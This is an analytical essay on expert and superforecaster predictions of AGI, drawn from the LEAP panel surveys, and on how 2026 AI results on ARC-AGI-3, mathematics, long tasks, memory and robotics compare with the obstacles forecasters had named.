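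Two other groups, superforecasters and members of the American public, answer the same questions. The superforecasters come from a list kept by the company Good Judgment, and most of them were in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Most of the people in the public sample had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies.

Experts can earn $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Together, the two groups wrote more than 600,000 words of reasons in those surveys.

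Surveying the same people again also makes changes of opinion easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and the eighth wave. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact on society by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Those increases can't be due to a change in who answered, as they could be in surveys that draw a new sample each time.

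### When the panel expects AGI

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

This target is easier than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys because it excludes physical work and allows a machine to cost more than a person. It is still demanding, because a single office job that AI does badly would rule out AGI. A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the target differently, requiring the system to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best person in a profession could be much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

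The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's central estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that the panel will reach such a majority before 2100. To get the overall chance for a given year, the two answers have to be multiplied:

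chance by year Y = 0.8 × (chance by year Y, if it happens before 2100)

This gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date in the institute's headline. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

By this calculation, the typical expert puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at only about one in five. So for most of the panel, the question of what would enable or block AGI by then is mainly about what would block it.

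### The obstacles that panelists have named

The institute's summary of Wave 8 mentions the question about enabling and blocking factors but doesn't give its wording or the possible answers, so it's unclear whether respondents chose from a list. The summary also doesn't include which factor respondents chose most often or the share of each group that chose each one. It refers readers to the panel's website for details.

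A summary can be misleading even when it includes a result. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that the full report on Wave 5, which covered when AI would beat the institute's forecasting benchmark, "tells a very different story from the summary". Good Judgment has an interest in how its forecasters compare with machines, but its complaint is a good reason not to guess at the Wave 8 results from a short announcement.

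An earlier pair of questions is the best substitute. In Wave 1, panelists answered the open question "What do you see as the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025?" and predicted which limitations experts would name by 2030. According to a staff comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, the team then made a list of the most common answers. Schuman and Presser recommended this order, with an open question first and a list afterwards. The open question wasn't entirely neutral, since it gave hallucination, short task horizons and limited metacognition as examples, two of which ended up on the list.

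In Wave 2, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would consider each item a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

| Limitation | Median expert's prediction | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (judging and correcting one's own thinking) and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalising to unfamiliar tasks | 50% | 25–60% |
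| Hallucination and inaccuracy | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Continual learning ranked first and memory last, although some researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably. On the panel's list, "memory" meant keeping information from one session to the next, a problem many panelists expected databases and saved notes to solve, while "continual learning" meant gaining new abilities after training. But the institute combined continual learning with metacognition, so the 55% may reflect worries about systems that don't notice their own mistakes more than worries about continual learning.

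Embodiment tied for second, and Murphy and colleagues say the panel agreed most strongly on robotics as a limitation. But Wave 8's definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks, so this limitation could hardly block AGI in that sense. If panelists kept to the definition, they should not have counted embodiment, one of the three most serious limitations in the table, when they answered about 2040.

The panelists' written reasons split the same way as their votes on scaling. Those who expected the limitations to fade tended to think that more computing power, parameters and data would improve reasoning, memory and embodiment. Those who expected the limitations to last often saw them as connected and thought that "we need entirely new architectures" to solve them. One forecaster who expected slow progress thought that even the middle of the institute's three scenarios for 2030 would require a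 "massive paradigm shift".

Panelists who expected slow progress also often cited the need for better training data and the cost of compute, and one expected energy to be "the chief bottleneck to AI progress". Some who expected rapid progress replied that competition between companies and between countries would bring in enough investment to remove such limits.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers Wave 4, from late 2025, in which panelists forecast how much of this investment would turn into data centres. The median expert expected the largest data centres to total 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86. The panel therefore expected hardware to keep growing, although 2.6 times the capacity in six years could still be too little for someone who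 thinks AGI needs a thousand times more compute. Panelists disagreed about why companies were building so fast. Some saw a bubble, while others thought better AI agents would earn enough to justify the cost.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The percentages in the table are predictions of how the panel will vote. They are easy to mistake for the probability that a limitation will last, or for the share of experts who considered it serious in 2025, and the institute made a similar mistake with another question.

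In Wave 1, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and as good as or better than the best people at most things in the rapid one. They then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match when the institute asks them in December 2030. The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% as the chance experts gave the rapid scenario.

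A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability, and compared the question to an election forecast. If Joe Biden is predicted to get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning could well be 90%. Similarly, one panelist might be sure that 23% of colleagues will choose rapid progress, while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but the first sees almost no chance that rapid progress will win the vote.

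A formula shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let P be the probability that the rapid scenario really is the closest match in 2030, a the share of the panel that would choose it if so, and b the share that would choose it even if not. The expected share of votes is then

share = P × a + (1 − P) × b

If the panel's judgment were perfect, a would be 1 and b would be 0, and the share would equal P. Suppose instead that 60% would recognise rapid progress if it had happened (a = 0.6) and 20% would see it if it hadn't (b = 0.2). A share of 23% would then mean P is 7.5%. If nobody would choose it by mistake (b = 0), the same share would mean P is about 38%.

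The same commenter had also pointed out that the scenarios were only "best matches". Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described still had to choose it as the closest, even though it included robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.

Another forum user, titotal, raised the point about probabilities with the institute, which changed both the paper and the launch post. The institute now says the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is closest. Titotal then published a detailed explanation of the error. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't give the probability readers likely wanted, which nobody can work out from the answers.

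A panel vote will also settle the AGI question in Wave 8. The institute avoided the earlier mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, so the 80% is a real probability. But the panel might not agree that AGI exists until years after it arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and then five years of argument over whether it is good enough at every office job should answer 2045. The four San Diego scholars who think AGI already exists could also consistently give a late date if they expected most of the panel to keep disagreeing with them.

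### What a date and a condition add

A deadline can change which obstacle matters most. A shortage of power stations could prevent AGI by 2040 but end by 2060, while a missing idea might be found next year or not for a century. Two researchers who agree about both problems could still name different ones as the biggest obstacle if one is thinking of the next 15 years and the other of the next 50.

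Conditional questions can also show how much an obstacle matters. In this invented example, a researcher gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040 and breaks that estimate down in the two ways shown here.

| Development | Chance that it happens | Chance of AGI by 2040 if it does | Chance of AGI by 2040 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a much better architecture by 2035 | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Electricity supply keeps up with demand | 80% | 22.5% | 10% |

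Each row gives an overall 20% chance of AGI. If the researcher were sure of the new architecture, that chance would rise to 50%, but being sure of the electricity would raise it only to 22.5%, because the researcher already expects to have enough. In a single-choice poll this person would pick new algorithms, and the result wouldn't show that a power shortage would halve the chance of AGI.

These gaps don't necessarily measure cause and effect. A world with plenty of electricity may also be one where investors have put more money into research, and the money could account for some of the difference.

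The method can also show that there is no single largest obstacle. If AGI by 2040 depends on four developments, each with a 67% chance given that the others happen, the chance of all four is about 20%. A researcher with these estimates would consider AGI unlikely by 2040 but could not honestly name a biggest obstacle.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditions of this kind since Wave 8, but to study the effects of AI progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes how respondents in Wave 9 considered specific progress scenarios, which helped to isolate the extra risk that rapid progress creates. To study obstacles, the institute would have to make electricity or a new architecture the condition and AGI the outcome.

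### Obstacles outside the laboratory

None of the four usual answers covers law, politics or public opinion. Some surveys deliberately exclude them. The panel's three scenarios for 2030 were about what AI could do, and the instructions said that regulation and social norms might keep people from using it.

Some of these factors still matter under the Wave 8 definition, because it requires AGI to be commercially available. A system that met every other condition would not count as AGI if a government kept it off the market. In Wave 9, panelists forecast the chance that a major government would restrict the release of a model. The definition also limits a system's cost to five times that of human labour, so expensive chips or electricity could rule out a system even if its abilities were good enough.

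The institute also compiled a list of eight barriers to adoption from the panel's answers to another open question. They include restrictive regulations, costs, difficulty integrating AI into existing work and people's lack of knowledge about AI. Regulations and costs could prevent AGI as Wave 8 defined it, but difficulty integrating AI and lack of knowledge mostly couldn't, because a product can be on sale without many people knowing how to use it. A respondent who didn't read the definition closely might still have named those two as things that would block AGI.

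Shortages that look technical can also have political causes. Panelists who expected AI's electricity use to grow slowly mentioned permits, transmission lines and water for cooling as well as chips. A researcher who answers "more hardware" in a poll may mean a problem that engineers can't solve without help from planning authorities.

In explaining a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, one panelist argued that language models might never produce the new insights needed to solve them. Developing a different kind of AI would take time, but the panelist thought the "true time bottleneck" would be persuading people who had done well from language models to look at the alternatives. The same could be true of AGI, in which case a poll of AI researchers would be a poor way to detect the problem, because the respondents would be the people who had overlooked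 the alternatives.

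## What became of the obstacles that researchers named

By December 2026, AI systems had overcome two of the obstacles researchers had named, at least on the tests meant to measure them. They could work out the rules of unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, and they had proved famous open problems in mathematics. They had also become much better at long tasks, mainly those whose results a program can check. They still didn't learn a job by doing it for months, and robots were much worse than people at most physical work. It is less clear whether the gains came from algorithms, data, hardware or scale.

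### Unfamiliar problems

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of François Chollet's ARC tests, came out in March 2026 and consists of puzzle games without instructions. A system sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. To score 100%, a system must finish every level at least as efficiently as a person playing for the first time.

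*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores up to July. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Setup that also preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
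| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 70% | 100% |

Scores on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, rose almost as fast. Entrants in its annual competition must run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the winning score went from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

The way Astra solved the games doesn't fully support either side of the debate about language models. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Chollet had called for systems that assemble programs, and Yann LeCun for systems with world models. Astra did a little of both, but it came out of the language-model research that Chollet and LeCun had criticised. Zeng and colleagues got a similar effect by instructing existing models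 to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to its weights.

These games are much simpler than most unfamiliar situations at work, because the whole board is visible and the rules are few. Models also still make an older mistake, which is to answer the familiar version of a question and miss a changed detail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in 8% of the wrong answers that 18 recent models gave to easy questions. For example, a model would give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different.

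### Original mathematics

A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work for one agent.

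Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. Kelly and colleagues also mention a computer-checked version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. One LEAP panelist had doubted that language models would ever produce the insights needed to solve such problems.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for Navier–Stokes. According to Live Science, he says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the idea, which would weaken this example but not the hundreds of others.

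AI has therefore closed the gap in proving things, which is what the survey asked about. But in the Millennium case, people had chosen the problem and stated it precisely, and a computer could check the answer. Deciding which problems are worth solving is a separate skill. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

### Long tasks

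METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

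Half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. If failures are equally likely at every moment of a task, a model with a 50% horizon of H hours completes a task of t hours with probability

0.5^(t/H)

If H is 27 hours, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 8.7 hours, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take about 23 minutes. Real failures don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why Arvind Narayanan's worry about reliability can still apply to a model with a very long headline horizon.

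The trend seems sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

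AI looks less capable in data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks reveals little about everyday work. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the companies' tasks are messier and their researchers probably give AI different work from what METR tests.

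METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff, who scored them, found none useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap on long tasks has therefore narrowed a great deal, but mostly where success is easy to check.

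### Memory and continual learning

The two columns of ARC-AGI-3 scores are the best recent evidence on memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these two changes on GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, the second setup raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and reduced the run's cost from about $26,000 to $19,000, because the model could reuse earlier work.

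Written notes can also help a system a lot if it keeps them well. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents that save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. They scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours, without any training of the model's weights on the test games.

These results support the LEAP members who expected saved notes to solve the memory problem but thought continual learning would remain an obstacle. Remembering what happened an hour ago in the same game is no longer much of an obstacle. None of these systems improves by updating its own weights as it works, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require that. A test of continual learning would have to check whether a system that had played a hundred games was better at the next one without retraining by its developers, and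 still good at everything it could do before. Continual learning will remain unsolved until systems pass such tests.

### The physical world

Robots improved in 2026, but the best results are from narrow trials. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a line that handles a thousand parts a day would need someone to deal with about 40 failures.

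General-purpose models are further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. A real robot would also face worn joints, slippery surfaces and people walking past.

Perception is part of the problem. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Many errors involved partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. A robot that takes parts from a crowded bin needs these same skills. People who include physical work in their definition of AGI can still reasonably name it as the biggest obstacle.

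### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

The usual way to divide the credit is to compare how fast compute and algorithms improved. The halving time of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* means that algorithms became about 2.7 times more efficient each year. Over roughly the same period, compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Because the two multiply, their shares are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale:

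compute's share = log(4.1) / (log(4.1) + log(2.7))

This comes to about 59%. Across Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for the halving time, the figure ranges from 43% to 71%, so even this simple method doesn't show that compute contributed more than half.

The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest otherwise. An invented example, using scores on a test of ability, shows how this affects the division of credit.

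| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 10 | 10 |
| Much compute | 20 | 50 |

Suppose a field gains 40 points by switching to a new method and using much more compute. If compute grows first, it adds 10 points and the new method then adds 30. If the new method comes first, it adds nothing, and the extra compute then adds all 40. An analyst can average the two orders and credit compute with 25 points and the method with 15, but this split is a convention and doesn't establish what caused the gain.

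Reasoning models are a stronger example of this. Reinforcement learning trains them to use extra compute while they answer, so the value of that compute depends on the training. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high levels of reasoning effort and counted how often it answered four versions of an easy question correctly on four tries each. With more effort, the figure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The extra compute helped much only where the model could use it well. It is hard to credit these results to hardware alone, given the small gain on visual tasks, or to training alone, given how badly the same trained model did at low effort.

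Part of the progress on unfamiliar problems came from something other than the four usual answers. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both ARC-AGI-3 setups, and the better score cost less to obtain, so the improvement came from better software around the model rather than more compute at test time. That software could loosely count as an algorithm, but keeping a record of one's work is hardly a new idea. Frieder concludes that top results came from "many complementary design, inference and training choices". Because the ARC-AGI-2 competition limits hardware, better models and methods must account for much of the rise in scores there. However, the language models that entrants start from may have taken far more compute to train than the competition allows.

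Reinforcement learning had an unusual advantage in mathematics because a program can check the results. According to Newsroom America, this kind of training drove the gains in coding and mathematics. A shortage of human-written data therefore mattered less than researchers who named data as an obstacle might have expected. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes also used a great deal of compute, which supports the case for hardware and scale. No one has published a comparison with a hundred agents, or with an older model given the same resources, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the model and the compute each contributed.

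The companies' own accounts differ on how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. It saw no significant speed-up from AI doing research. But The News International reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

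METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times and the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

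If METR is right, AI labour is another input to research, alongside human effort, compute and data. This makes the usual answers even harder to separate, because AI systems that do research find better algorithms but run on chips, so a company with more hardware can run more of them.

More compute and new ideas can also improve models at the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) discusses a sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's pre-trained models predict text. In gw's account, the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips grew. When it solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of research and the unused compute within months. gw says this is partly guesswork, but it plausibly explains why the curve alone can't show whether compute or ideas caused the jump.

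### How the forecasts scored

Most published forecasts of AI abilities since 2024 underestimated the pace of progress. The table compares median forecasts with results. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming, SWE-bench Verified tests the repair of real software, and Cybench tests cybersecurity skills.

| Who forecast | What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
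|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| 2025 AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 2025 AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
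| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

AI progress quickly outpaced the LEAP forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that experts didn't expect a score of 33% on the programming test until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. The test had 15 hard problems, so solving five was enough, and other models had already solved three between them. The time-horizon survey was still open when METR published a time horizon within 20 minutes of the one experts had forecast for the end of the year. The starting point had been 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert didn't expect a time horizon of 8 hours until 2030.

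People who follow the field closely made similar mistakes. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess already looked much too low.

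Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. One reason for the error was doubt that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

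The 2025 results reported by Epoch AI are more mixed. The 421 people who took the AI Digest survey forecast most benchmark scores well, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, which is unusually early, but those who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about as accurately. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to be decades away if they think benchmarks don't measure what AI still lacks.

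A forecast that proved too slow is limited evidence that the forecaster misjudged the obstacles, because a date depends both on what someone thinks is missing and on how long they think it will take to find. A researcher in 2024 might have said that original mathematics needed a better training method and that nobody would have it before 2054. If large-scale reinforcement learning was that method, the researcher was right about the obstacle even though the date was 28 years too late. Similarly, the three-quarters of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough may have been right about the obstacle, since the systems of 2026 combined scale with new training methods and better software.

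Anyone who said that language models could never handle unfamiliar puzzles or find new proofs was wrong about the obstacle itself, unless the systems that did so differ in some essential way from language models. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress are also likely to overestimate how long other obstacles will last, so LEAP's 55% for metacognition and continual learning may be too high.

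Not all of these errors carry over to other obstacles, though. Forecasters most clearly underestimated the speed of progress on tasks with checkable answers, and continual learning and physical work have fewer such tasks. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

### The claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Both companies profit from enthusiasm about AI. A week later, the AGI Society, which connects researchers working on general AI, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had defined AGI or given a test for it.

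The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and noted that none of these tests is generally accepted. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on a computer-use test, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities in the comparison. The society also pointed out that a more capable internal model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra had helped to check it. Combining the achievements of different systems can make it seem that one system has them all.

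Whether the claim is true depends on how AGI is defined. Astra meets Blaise Agüera y Arcas's loose standard but probably not LEAP's much stricter one. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but those games cover a small part of what people can learn. The AGI Society reports that ARC Prize warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

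The main evidence against the claim comes from work that is hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, so their point is about which abilities are improving. METR's finding that its staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed for them is consistent with such a gap.

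Consistency is another weakness. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to give four correct answers to each of its four questions, 16 in all, and the same models passed only 85.8% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. It would have passed about 70% if its mistakes had been spread randomly over all its answers, so it was mostly failing the same few questions every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right on some tries.

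AI compares better with people than the exam's name suggests. Four people tried the first question in each group and were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. These figures probably overstate people's accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had already removed questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. They had also kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, which makes the models look worse than they would on everyday questions. Nobody asked people to answer the same question 16 times in a row, so the study shows that AI is unreliable on some simple tasks, but not that people are more consistent.
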